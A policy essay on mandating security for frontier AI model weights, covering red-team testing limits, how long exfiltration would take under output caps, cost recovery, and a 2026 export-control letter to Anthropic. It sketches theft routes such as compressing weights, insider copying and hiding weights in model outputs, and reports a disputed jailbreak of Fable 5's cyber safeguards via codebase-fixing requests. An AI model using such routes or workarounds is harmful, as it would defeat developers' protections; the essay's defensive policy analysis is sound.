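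Successful defences in a few tests are limited evidence of security. Suppose that ten independent test attacks all fail. If each attack had a 26 percent chance of success, all ten would still fail about one time in 20, so at the usual 95 percent level of confidence the tests rule out only success rates above 26 percent. Lowering that limit to 5 percent would take 59 failed attacks in a row, and no developer is likely to face that many serious tests in a year.

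This calculation also assumes that the testers are as good as the real attackers. A foreign intelligence service may know of software flaws that no tester has heard of, and it can bribe or threaten an employee, which testers cannot do. A successful test attack is much more informative than a failed one, because it proves that a weakness exists and shows the developer where it is. Regulators should probably use red-team exercises to find problems and be wary of accepting a clean result as certification.

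### An illustrative example: how long a theft would take

A hypothetical model helps show the difference between the two kinds of rule. Suppose it has one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), each stored in one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Sending the file out over a connection limited to 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s) would take 800,000 seconds, or about nine days. At 1 Mbit/s, it would take about 93 days.

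A prescriptive version of the rule might read: "Hardware must limit all traffic leaving the weight store to 1 Mbit/s." An inspector could test this in an afternoon. An outcome-based version might read: "The developer must detect and stop any attempt to remove a usable copy of the weights before the copy is complete." A developer that could reliably catch an intruder within 30 days could allow about 3 Mbit/s, and one that needed five days could allow about 18 Mbit/s. The outcome-based version is more flexible, but the inspector has to decide whether to believe the developer's claim about its detection time.

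An intruder who can run software next to the weights could compress the file before sending it. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight would halve the transfer time at 1 Mbit/s to about 46 days, often with only a modest loss of quality. The developer would still comply with the prescriptive cap, but the cap would protect the weights for only half as long. Under the outcome rule, the developer would have to allow for compression, but lawyers could argue over how badly a copy can perform and still count as "usable".

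A cap on network traffic does not stop an insider from copying the weights to a drive and carrying it out of the building. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold one terabyte. The prescriptive rule would need further clauses on drives, searches and building access, and its drafters would have to anticipate every route. The outcome rule covers every route from the start, but it is harder to test because a patient insider might wait years for a good opportunity, or might be one of the people who investigate the alarms.

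A model that serves the public has to send out its answers, and an intruder could try to disguise pieces of the weights as answers. If each customer receives 50 tokens a second at four bytes per token, one customer uses 1,600 bits per second, so a cap of 1 megabit per second on outgoing data would allow only 625 customers at a time. A service with a million simultaneous customers would need 1.6 gigabits per second, enough to send out the whole weight file in 83 minutes.

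The developer could divide the service among 1,000 groups of machines, each with its own copy of the model and a separate cap of 1.6 Mbit/s. An intruder who controlled one group would then need about 58 days, but one who controlled all of them could take a different piece of the model from each and again finish in 83 minutes. The outcome rule would let the developer work out a suitable arrangement, but a regulator would have trouble judging whether it was safe.

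A fixed output cap makes most sense for a store that does not serve customers, such as an archive of finished models. Where the public uses a model, the cap has to be so high, or the service split into such small parts, that other controls matter more. This may partly explain why the experts RAND consulted disagreed about output limits.

### Controls that nobody has standardised

A regulator that copied an existing list of controls would miss important measures. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures that RAND recommends for SL2 to SL4 with five widely used documents, including NIST's general catalogue, CISA's performance goals and the payment-card standard. They found no detailed standard for several of the most important measures. One is monitoring how people and software interact with the weights. Another is confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data isolated even while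 working on it. Developers have begun to use it, but nobody had tried it at the scale frontier models require.

Output limits have no standard either, so the prescriptive rule in the example could not cite one for its technical details. The outcome rule has the same problem, because Mitch and colleagues also found no standard for simulated thefts of weights, whether by automated software or by a human team. Two testers could run very different exercises and both call the result a pass. Congress therefore cannot avoid the lack of standards by choosing one type of rule over the other.

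Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from a technology policy think tank, looked at the buildings where developers train their models. It found that the most commonly used security standards still work for ordinary data centres but that nobody designed them for AI training. It identified six main gaps:

- **Internal traffic.** Conventional defences inspect data as it enters or leaves a data centre. During training, most of the traffic flows between chips inside, in volumes too large for the usual inspection tools.
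- **Management systems.** Separate controllers let staff restart machines and update them remotely. An intruder who took over these controllers could spread through the whole cluster.
- **Hardware suppliers.** The developer has to trust the software built into chips, network cards and switches, and there are too few suppliers for it to demand much of them.
- **Checkpoints.** Developers save copies of a model during training so that they can recover from a failure. Each copy is also something a thief can carry away, and existing standards do not adequately cover them.
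- **Detection and response.** Monitoring tools may not keep up with the data, and shutting down a cluster to remove an intruder wastes expensive computing time.
- **Physical security.** Outside classified facilities, standards rarely require enough protection against spies who pick up the electronic signals that equipment gives off.

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from NIST's strictest set of controls and adding an "overlay", a supplement that adapts them to AI. This would be quicker than writing a new standard, and NIST is already working on its own overlays. The foundation's study considered only data centres that one company owns and uses for training, so it does not deal with customer traffic. An overlay based on it would cover the weights during training but not once the model was in public use.

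NIST could still move too slowly. It has started a pilot project to publish early drafts of AI standards, but Mitch and colleagues warn that this could lock in particular methods before anyone knows which work best. Locking in methods too early is more dangerous in a mandate than in guidance, because developers can ignore bad guidance.

### What is known about results

The record of health care organisations and defence contractors is good evidence that a mandate achieves little if companies assess their own compliance. Outside audits can also be too shallow. In 2024, the health department's inspector general found that the department's security audits were too narrow to show whether organisations were protecting electronic health records effectively.

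These findings concern compliance. It is much less clear whether mandates prevent attacks, and Mitch and colleagues could not tell which kind of regime produces the best security. Simply comparing industries would be misleading, because governments tend to regulate industries that already have serious problems. Mandates also often require companies to report incidents, so a regulated industry can look less secure just because it reports more.

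TSA's rewrite could have provided a better comparison, because the same companies worked under a prescriptive directive for one year and an outcome-based one afterwards. Dragos, which sells cybersecurity products and services, predicts that operators could avoid the most common weaknesses it found in 2021 by carrying out the main measures in the 2022 directive. TSA's inspection records could show what happened, but TSA has not published them.

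Before an AI security rule takes effect, a regulator could plan how to measure whether it works. It could test every covered developer at the start, repeat the same tests each year, and publish the combined results without naming anyone. With so few developers, the figures would be rough, and readers might guess which company had done badly. The results would still be better evidence than exists for most of the regimes Congress might copy.

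### Combining a minimum list with tests

Mitch and colleagues' model statute for AI combines both kinds of rule. Developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model would have to install a fixed set of controls, roughly equivalent to SL3, and also meet outcome standards at about SL3 to SL4. Government specialists would test their defences. Developers using between 10^23 and 10^26 operations would need only the fixed controls and a yearly audit, while those below that range would certify their own compliance with the basic controls. Self-certification has a poor record, but that weakness matters less for models that few states would try to steal.

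The best fit for model weights seems to be a hybrid rule that lists basic controls but sets an outcome for defence against state hackers. Security experts largely agree on the basic controls, so a regulator could require multifactor authentication, a log of everyone who opens the weights, and an inventory of every copy, including checkpoints. These controls wouldn't interfere much with research, and an inspector could check them without being a specialist in espionage. Experts disagree about what works against state hackers, so a detailed list of defences would probably force developers to spend money on the wrong things. For that threat, the rule should specify the kind of attacker a developer must be able to stop and let the developer decide how.

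The description of the attacker would need to be specific enough to test defenses against. It might describe a team of a certain size, with a year to work, a set budget and one recruited employee. Like the NRC, the regulator could publish an outline and give the details only to people with security clearances. It would have to revise the description as hackers improved, and AI may speed up their improvement.

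Developers might object to paying for both approaches, and argue that a company able to defeat a skilled test team should not also have to satisfy a checklist. But testers try only a few routes and may miss a neglected server that the next intruder finds. The checklist also gives the regulator something to enforce if it loses its testers, which could easily happen. Mitch and colleagues suggest that specialists from the NSA or CISA could carry out the tests, as they already do free of charge for defence contractors, but recent cuts could leave CISA with too few specialists.

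Private firms could do some of the testing. The regulator should choose them, because a developer that picks its own testers will be tempted to pick lenient ones. The regulator should also punish developers for hiding a weakness or failing to fix it, but not for failing the test itself. Otherwise developers would press for narrow tests they were sure to pass. The test reports would need strong protection, since each would amount to instructions for stealing the weights.

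Such a rule could include output limits without setting a single national figure. The regulator could require each developer to calculate how long a thief would need to remove a compressed but usable copy of the weights from each place it keeps them. Testers would then simulate a theft and time how long the security team took to stop it. If a thief could remove a copy in nine days and the team needed twelve, the developer would have to lower the limit or respond faster.

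## Who pays for required security

A rule that combined a list of basic controls with simulated thefts would require AI developers to buy equipment, hire security staff and undergo testing. Most large utilities under a security mandate can pass such costs on to customers. AI developers have no guarantee that they can do the same, although some are far richer than any utility.

### How a utility recovers its costs

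A regulated utility is usually the only supplier in its area, so a public commission limits what it can charge. State commissions approve most household electricity rates, and FERC approves rates for interstate transmission. The traditional method, cost-of-service ratemaking, starts with the total that the utility needs to collect in a year:

**Revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)**

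Operating costs include wages, repairs and software subscriptions. Depreciation spreads the price of equipment over the years it is in use. The rate base is the part of that price customers have not yet paid off, and the allowed return is the percentage investors may earn on it.

Suppose a utility with one million customers buys $50 million of security equipment that will last ten years, and the commission allows an 8 percent return. Depreciation is $5 million a year, and the first year's return is 8 percent of $50 million, or $4 million. Before taxes and running costs, the purchase adds $9 million to the first year's revenue requirement, or 75 cents a month for each customer. The charge falls as the rate base shrinks.

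| Year | Rate base at start | Depreciation | Return at 8% | Total | Monthly cost per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50m | $5m | $4.0m | $9.0m | 75 cents |
| 2 | $45m | $5m | $3.6m | $8.6m | 72 cents |
| 5 | $30m | $5m | $2.4m | $7.4m | 62 cents |
| 10 | $5m | $5m | $0.4m | $5.4m | 45 cents |

Over the ten years, customers pay $72 million for $50 million of equipment. The other $22 million compensates investors for tying up their money. If they could have earned 8 percent elsewhere at the same risk, the mandate leaves them no better or worse off.

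The commission can refuse to let the utility charge customers for spending that it finds imprudent. In a prudence review, it asks whether a reasonable manager would have made the same decision with the information available at the time. A mandate helps the utility justify spending because the law required it, though the commission may still decide that the utility overpaid. Voluntary security spending is harder to defend because the utility has to argue for protection against attacks that may never come, and it may not want to describe its weaknesses at a public hearing.

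New rates also take time to come into effect. If the utility installs the equipment in January and its new rates start a year later, it misses the first year's $9 million. It usually cannot collect that money afterwards, because the law generally bars regulators from raising a rate to make up for past underpayment. Later delays can benefit the utility. If the commission sets rates to collect $8.6 million in the second year and does not change them for the next two, the utility keeps collecting that amount while its costs fall to $8.2 million and then $7.8 million. Many transmission owners avoid most of these gaps by using a formula that updates their rates every year.

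The method also treats equipment and staff differently. A utility that spends $5 million on monitoring hardware earns a return on it, but one that spends $5 million on analysts only gets its money back. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out in 1962 that a utility whose allowed return exceeds its real cost of capital can profit from buying more equipment than it needs. Such a utility could buy a security monitoring system and then hire too few people to read its alarms.

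### A reward for voluntary spending

In 2021, Congress told FERC to reward utilities for security spending that no rule required. FERC responded with *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment* (2023), or Order 893, which allows rewards for spending that materially improves a utility's cybersecurity, either through technology and services or through a programme for sharing information about threats. Spending doesn't qualify if a law, a reliability standard, a merger condition or a legal settlement already requires it.

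A utility can show that its spending qualifies in three ways, according to FERC's *Cybersecurity Incentives*, a guide for applicants. It can choose an item from a pre-qualified list, in which case anyone who objects must prove that the item would not help that utility. The original list had only two entries, internal network monitoring and an information-sharing programme run by the Energy Department. The utility can also propose something that is not on the list, but it must then prove the benefit itself, for example by citing a CISA recommendation. Finally, it can comply early with a reliability standard that FERC has approved but that has not yet taken effect.

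FERC had proposed two rewards in 2022. The first would have added two percentage points to the return on the shareholders' part of an investment. If shareholders had financed half of the $50 million of equipment in the example, they would have earned an extra $500,000 in the first year and $2.75 million over ten years. Consumer advocates and several state regulators objected. Michigan's commission argued that the financial risk of a cyberattack already gave utilities a much stronger reason to invest. FERC dropped the higher return because services, training and subscriptions make up much of the cost of security, and it reasoned that its other proposal would encourage this spending without raising bills too much.

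Under the reward that FERC adopted, a utility can treat some running costs as if they were equipment. It would normally recover the cost of a $1 million monitoring contract within the year. It can instead spread the recovery over up to five years and earn a return on the unpaid balance. At 8 percent, that return totals $240,000 over the full five years. Because the utility has to wait for its money, it gains only to the extent that 8 percent exceeds its cost of capital. Ohio's consumer advocate complained that customers would pay more in total, and FERC replied that they would benefit from paying later. Both points are correct. The reward is small because a payment plan that is roughly fair to customers leaves little extra for the utility.

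The reward normally covers expenses for the first five years after FERC approves it, but stops once the spending becomes mandatory. A utility that adopts internal monitoring before CIP-015 requires it could collect the reward until October 2028, or longer if its own deadline is later. The Maryland and Pennsylvania commissions warned that this would encourage delay, since utilities help draft the standards that would end the payments. FERC conceded that drafting teams might stretch out the transition to a new standard, but said it would keep checking whether the proposed dates were reasonable.

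By 27 September 2024, almost 15 months after the order took effect, no utility had applied. Morgan Lewis' *Why Haven't FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities?* (2024) attributes this mainly to the small reward. Most security projects cost a few million dollars, so the extra return is modest, and legal fees could exceed it if anyone contested the application. The law firm also criticises the short list of pre-qualified items and the exclusion of companies that sell power at market prices. Another likely reason is that utilities already doing the work had little to claim, because only new spending qualifies, except for information-sharing programmes. Some utilities may have applied since 2024, but the slow start suggests that a small financial reward does not replace a mandate.

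### Companies that cannot simply raise their rates

Large monopoly utilities can absorb the cost of security mandates more easily than other utilities, but even their costs can be substantial. In comments that FERC summarised, a group of transmission customers pointed out that Dominion Energy Virginia had won state approval in 2019 to spend $910.3 million over ten years on cybersecurity, physical security and telecommunications.

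No good estimate exists for the total cost of the CIP standards. FERC (2026) estimates that the paperwork costs 1,492 US organisations $64.4 million a year, or about $43,000 each on average. The new monitoring standard accounts for 340 hours of paperwork a year at each of roughly 400 organisations. These estimates leave out the equipment and the staff who run it, which probably cost far more.

Competitive generators sell at market prices and have no captive customers to bill. The running costs of the last plant needed to meet demand usually set the price. Security equipment is a fixed cost, so it does not directly raise that price, and generators pay for it out of profit. In some regions they can recover part of the cost through markets that pay them to keep plants available.

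More than 2,500 companies had permission to sell at market prices in 2019. Under Order 893, they can get the reward only if they file a rate based on their costs. FERC argued that they should not charge market prices and also recover their security costs separately. Commissioner James Danly dissented, saying that Congress had not asked for this exclusion and calling the order "a tepid response". FERC's argument is reasonable as a matter of pricing, since a company that keeps the profits when prices are high should also bear its costs. But the rule denies the reward to many of the companies that could make the most use of it.

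Small municipal water systems can raise their rates, but they have few customers to share the cost. A security programme costing $100,000 a year adds 8 cents to each monthly bill in a system with 100,000 customers, but $8.33 in a town with 1,000. Local officials often set these rates and have to answer to the people who pay them. This lends some support to the water associations' complaint that small systems could not afford EPA's inspections.

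FERC caps many oil pipelines' rates with an inflation index. The cap rises by the same percentage for all of these pipelines, regardless of what each has spent on security. FERC can account for industry-wide increases in security costs when it reviews the index every five years. A pipeline can ask for a rate based on its own costs, but it has to show that those costs have risen substantially more than the index. Some companies covered by TSA's directives therefore had to pay for security first, without being sure they could recover the money.

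### What an AI developer could afford

A frontier AI developer is more like a competitive power generator than a monopoly utility. No commission guarantees its revenue, and many of its customers can switch to another model within days. If every developer has to use a security control that makes each answer more expensive to produce, prices can rise across the industry. The cost of a one-off purchase is harder to pass on, because the developer has already paid it by the time it competes for the next customer.

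The largest developers could still pay for a great deal of security. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported more than $400 billion in revenue and about $91 billion in capital spending for 2025. A security programme costing $1 billion a year would equal about 0.25 percent of that revenue, or about 1 percent of the capital spending. The $50 million of equipment that cost the utility's customers 75 cents a month would equal about 0.01 percent of Alphabet's revenue.

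Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, and much of its capital spending supports search and cloud customers, so these figures show what the parent company can afford, not what its AI business earns. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to draw on and have relied heavily on investors. For a hypothetical independent developer with $20 billion in revenue, the same $1 billion programme would take 5 percent of revenue, which could matter to a company already losing money. Developers generally do not publish their security budgets, so it is hard to say how close $1 billion is to the cost of SL4.

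The larger cost may be slower research. Suppose a developer owns a $10 billion computing cluster that will be obsolete in five years. The cluster loses about $5.5 million in value each day, so shutting it down for ten days to search for an intruder would waste about $55 million of computing, more than the utility in the example paid for its equipment. If the developer also employs 2,000 researchers at $1 million a year each, and extra approvals and isolated networks take up 5 percent of their time, that costs another $100 million a year.

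These sums leave out the value of releasing a model earlier than a rival. A utility can show its commission an invoice for a firewall, but a developer has no similar record of the discoveries its researchers would have made without the new controls. Even if Congress created something like a rate case for AI, no regulator could work out how much to repay for such losses, and the developer would have an incentive to exaggerate them.

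Weak security can slow research too. A developer that finds an intruder may have to stop work while it checks which systems are safe, and it may lose customers if a model is stolen. So the burden of a mandate is only the delay it adds to what the developer would have suffered without it. Nobody outside the companies can measure this added delay well, and I doubt the companies can either.

### When every rival has to pay

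A rule that binds every rival could remove the competitive disadvantage that Mitch and colleagues describe. Suppose two developers would each earn $1 billion a year if neither spent anything on security and no theft occurred. Good security costs each developer $100 million a year, including the cost of delayed research. A developer that skimps on security loses an average of $150 million a year to theft. If only one skimps, it releases its models sooner and takes $200 million of business from the other.

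| One developer's yearly profit | Rival pays for security | Rival skimps |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for security | $900m | $700m |
| Developer skimps | $1,050m | $850m |

A developer earns $150 million more by skimping on security, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skimp and earn $850 million each, although each would earn $900 million if both paid for security. A rule requiring both to pay would leave each $50 million better off, before counting any benefit to the public.

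It would still need strong enforcement, because each developer would gain $150 million a year by secretly breaking it. If a regulator had a one-in-three chance of catching the violation, the fine would have to exceed $450 million to make cheating unprofitable. That is 45 times the largest CIP penalty as of early 2019. The daily fines that Mitch and colleagues propose would take about three months to reach that amount.

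The result changes if theft costs a careless developer only $50 million a year. Both developers would then earn $950 million by skimping on security and $900 million under the rule, so they would have good reason to oppose the rule even if it prevented much larger harm to other people. This case seems more realistic for defences against foreign states.

Foreign competition could also turn developers against a rule. Suppose that theft again costs a careless developer $150 million, but while American developers wait for security approvals, a foreign company outside the rule takes $80 million of business from each of them. Each American developer's profit under the rule falls to $820 million, less than it earned without the rule. Congress could apply the rule to any company that sells access to its models in the United States, but it could not stop a foreign developer from competing elsewhere.

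Many leading Chinese developers and some American companies also publish their model weights, so they have no secret weights to protect. A rule on weight security would burden only developers that keep their weights private, and they would still have to compete with free models. They may be able to charge enough to cover the added security cost, but only while their models remain better.

### Tax credits, grants and government services

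The government could share the cost of AI developers' security, since much of the benefit would go to people outside the companies. The argument against this is that developers choose to build something that foreign governments want to steal, and they keep the profits.

A tax credit would be the easiest subsidy to run. With a 25 percent credit, a developer that bought $50 million of equipment would pay $12.5 million less in tax but would still have to cover the other $37.5 million. A company with no taxable profit would get nothing unless Congress made the credit refundable or let the company sell it. Developers would also be tempted to relabel ordinary computing costs as security. If the credit covered only equipment, it would favor spending on equipment over staff, a bias that Order 893 tried to reduce.

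Grants suit organisations that cannot pay at all. In remarks that Danly quoted in his dissent, Senator Joe Manchin said the 2021 infrastructure law included $1.9 billion for cybersecurity in transport, energy and water. Such money is better spent on small water systems than on AI developers with billions of dollars in revenue. A grant could still make sense for work that helps every developer but that none would fund alone, such as a standard method for simulating the theft of model weights.

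The government can also supply services that developers cannot buy. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers more access to threat intelligence, test attacks run by the government, and the programmes that vet people for sensitive jobs. A developer cannot look up, for example, whether a foreign intelligence service has approached one of its employees. These services require little from developers except staff time, but they depend on agencies having people to spare. Mitch and colleagues give this kind of voluntary cooperation a low rating for security because it would help only the companies that took part, and only in certain areas.

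None of these subsidies would require developers to do anything, so they work better alongside a mandate than in place of one. Congress could copy Order 893's rule on early compliance by paying part of the cost for developers that meet a new standard before its deadline and ending the payments when the standard takes effect. The payments would have to be much larger than the reward utilities receive to influence a frontier AI developer. A faster connection to the grid might be worth more to some developers than any tax credit, and would cost taxpayers less.

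## Export controls and emergency economic powers

The Commerce Department can already give orders to a single AI developer. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. BIS can use an "is-informed" letter to notify one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. In June 2026, the department sent such a letter to Anthropic, which switched off its two most capable models for every customer the same night.

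### The letter of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. The letter's main instruction, quoted in the Bloomberg report *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* in The Straits Times, required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, which for a wilful violation of export law can reach $1 million and 20 years in prison.

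The letter also covered "deemed exports". If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in the same office, the law treats this as an export to Canada. Anthropic therefore needed a licence for foreign customers living in the United States and for its own foreign staff. It could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

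Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the department on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and fix security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to DW's account of a letter seen by Reuters.

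Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Fortune, 2026). The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* found that Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions later that month, although it no longer needed a licence. It also noted that the government never published anything about the episode in the Federal Register, its official journal.

### Disputed accounts of the trigger

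The dates and main instructions are well documented, but the reason for the letter is not. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the letter, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be right if he cited the kind of risk the regulations require but gave no facts to support it.

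Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the warning to a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive passed it to officials. According to *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), a security researcher who had seen the work called it defensive research and disputed the word "jailbreak".

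Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic said the government had never raised this. No published account says officials thought that someone had stolen the weights or that Anthropic was guarding them badly.

### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The department can impose interim controls, and the statute's example is a letter to one company. But the government must first identify the technology through a process that includes public comment. Commerce invited comments on AI as a broad category in 2018, and a court might have to decide whether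 that was enough to cover two models released eight years later.

Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern some factual basis. However, the letter applied to every foreign person, including citizens of close allies, a scope the firm called unprecedented.

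### Whether using a model is an export

Most customers use frontier models over the internet, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no code or controlled technology. Companies have relied on those opinions since, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website when Mayer Brown wrote.

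Mayer Brown also questions whether a model counts as "technology". The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick's letter did not say what that item was. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress that has not become law, would let BIS regulate remote access. BIS lobbied for the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This suggests that BIS thought it lacked this power. The states made a similar point against EPA's water memorandum.

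The government's best answer is that some model replies are more than a service. If a model writes working attack code for a user in another country, something of military value has crossed the border, much as if an engineer had emailed the code. This seems a good reason to control certain replies, but a weaker reason to require a licence before a Canadian can ask the model to summarise a contract.

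Commerce has since claimed more power over remote access. On 19 November 2026, it published a rule on renting out advanced chips. A supplier now needs a licence to send such chips to any data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will rent more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the claim by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that its rules had prohibited this since 2023. The law firm WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule. The rule concerns exported physical goods, so a court could uphold it and still find that Commerce had no power over a customer's conversation with a model running in Virginia.

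### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June, asking the court to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

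Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the law firm that represented Legion. No judge ruled on whether the letter was lawful, so Commerce could send another on the same grounds.

A future challenger would have a harder time than the states that sued EPA, because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that requires notice and comment and lets courts strike down unreasonable agency decisions. Hoefer objects that the government is making AI policy through individual enforcement decisions instead of a public process. The criticism is fair but would probably not win a case, because the challenger would have to show that officials had gone entirely beyond their powers. In 2025 the Supreme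 Court compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

Constitutional claims are still possible, and Anthropic has won one in a separate dispute. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In August, a federal judge ruled that this violated Anthropic's constitutional rights (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the government's supporting record "slim". A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, but this one suggests that officials who single out a developer on security grounds should keep evidence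 of the danger.

### The rule that controlled model weights

The federal government once had an export rule specifically for model weights. A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added them to the list of controlled items through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. BIS did not think any existing model had reached that threshold but expected some to do so soon. A developer would need a licence to send such a model's weights to any country, and officials would normally refuse unless the destination was on a short list of favoured countries.

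The rule did not cover weights that a developer had already published. It also left out private models trained with less computing than the most powerful published one, since a foreign government could download something comparable. Hoefer calls this an incremental-risk approach, because whether a model is controlled depends on what it would add to what an adversary can already get. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5. The alternative is to control any model with a dangerous capability, whatever else is available. Officials can do this without studying every rival model, but the controls would cover far more models.

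The Diffusion Rule also used access to chips to improve security abroad. Data centre operators could earn a general authorisation to receive advanced chips by accepting conditions on security and access, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. Officials reviewing exports were to consider the destination, the amount of computing power or the model's performance, and the security requirements the recipient had agreed to, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). A foreign data centre that wanted American chips or weights would have had a commercial reason to protect them.

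Nobody found out how well this would work, because in May 2025 the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce any of the rule. Most of it required compliance from 15 May 2025, and some of the security requirements from January 2026, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025). The chip rule of November 2026 formally repealed the earlier rule, including the control on weights and the special authorisation for data centres, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

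Even if the rule had survived, it would have done little to protect weights stored in the United States. A developer that kept every copy in Texas would not have needed a licence, so it would not have had to meet any security condition. This might have encouraged developers to keep their best models at home, which is probably safer than spreading copies around the world. But foreign hackers can reach a server in Texas over the internet, and a licence requirement would not stop them.

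### Reports under the Defense Production Act

Biden had earlier used a different law, the Defense Production Act, to get information from developers about their security at home. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, mainly so that the president could make companies put military orders first. It also lets the government collect information about the industries that national defence depends on. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports from companies developing the most powerful models, with an initial threshold of 10^26 training operations for most models. The companies had to describe their training plans and safety tests, say who held the model weights, and list the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting those weights.

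Reporting was mandatory, since a company that wilfully refused to answer could face prosecution. But the duty did not set a minimum level of protection, so a developer with poor security could comply by describing it truthfully. Officials could still have used the reports to identify which developers were furthest behind and to help write a standard.

In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not completed the rule when Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. Critics had argued that Congress never meant the Defense Production Act for routine oversight of a new technology, and no court settled the question. A president who used the act to make developers install particular defences would be interpreting it much more broadly than Biden did. Congress also has to renew most of the act periodically, so it is an unreliable basis for a lasting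 regime.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat block or regulate a wide range of transactions. Presidents have used it to freeze the assets of foreign hackers. Attempts to steal AI models could plausibly justify declaring an emergency, but the act's main powers cover property in which a foreign country or citizen has some interest. The act therefore suits a ban on selling model access to a Chinese company but is a poor fit for an order telling an American developer how to store its own files on its premises.

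The act also does not allow the president to regulate the exchange of information or "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020, two federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok partly for this reason. An AI developer could argue that a model's answers are informational materials too. The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), holding that it did not authorise tariffs. Sanctions on a foreign company that bought stolen weights would be much easier to defend in court than a security standard for the developer they were taken from.

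### Could a licence require better security?

Lutnick's letter took effect much faster than any other measure described so far. Anthropic complied within hours, whereas TSA took 20 days to issue its first pipeline directive. The letter also affected at least one other company. According to Mayer Brown, another developer announced on the day of the partial exemption that it was limiting its next release to a small group of partners at the government's request.

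But the letter only controlled who could use the models, so Anthropic's weights were no harder to steal after the shutdown than before. The shutdown also harmed customers with no connection to the alleged risk. At the G7 summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that America would damage its own AI companies if it could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. Foreign customers can instead choose Chinese models that they can download and run themselves.

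Commerce could get closer to a security mandate by attaching security conditions to export licences, as it already does for chips. In January 2026, it agreed to consider licences for certain advanced chips going to China if security requirements were met (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, the requirements cover the chips' physical security and the buyer's procedures for preventing unauthorised remote access.

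How much security a licence could demand of an AI developer depends on what the developer needs the licence for.

| What the developer wants to do | Is it an export? | Security a licence could plausibly require |
|---|---|---|
| Send advanced chips to its data centre abroad | Yes | Guards, access controls and customer checks at that site |
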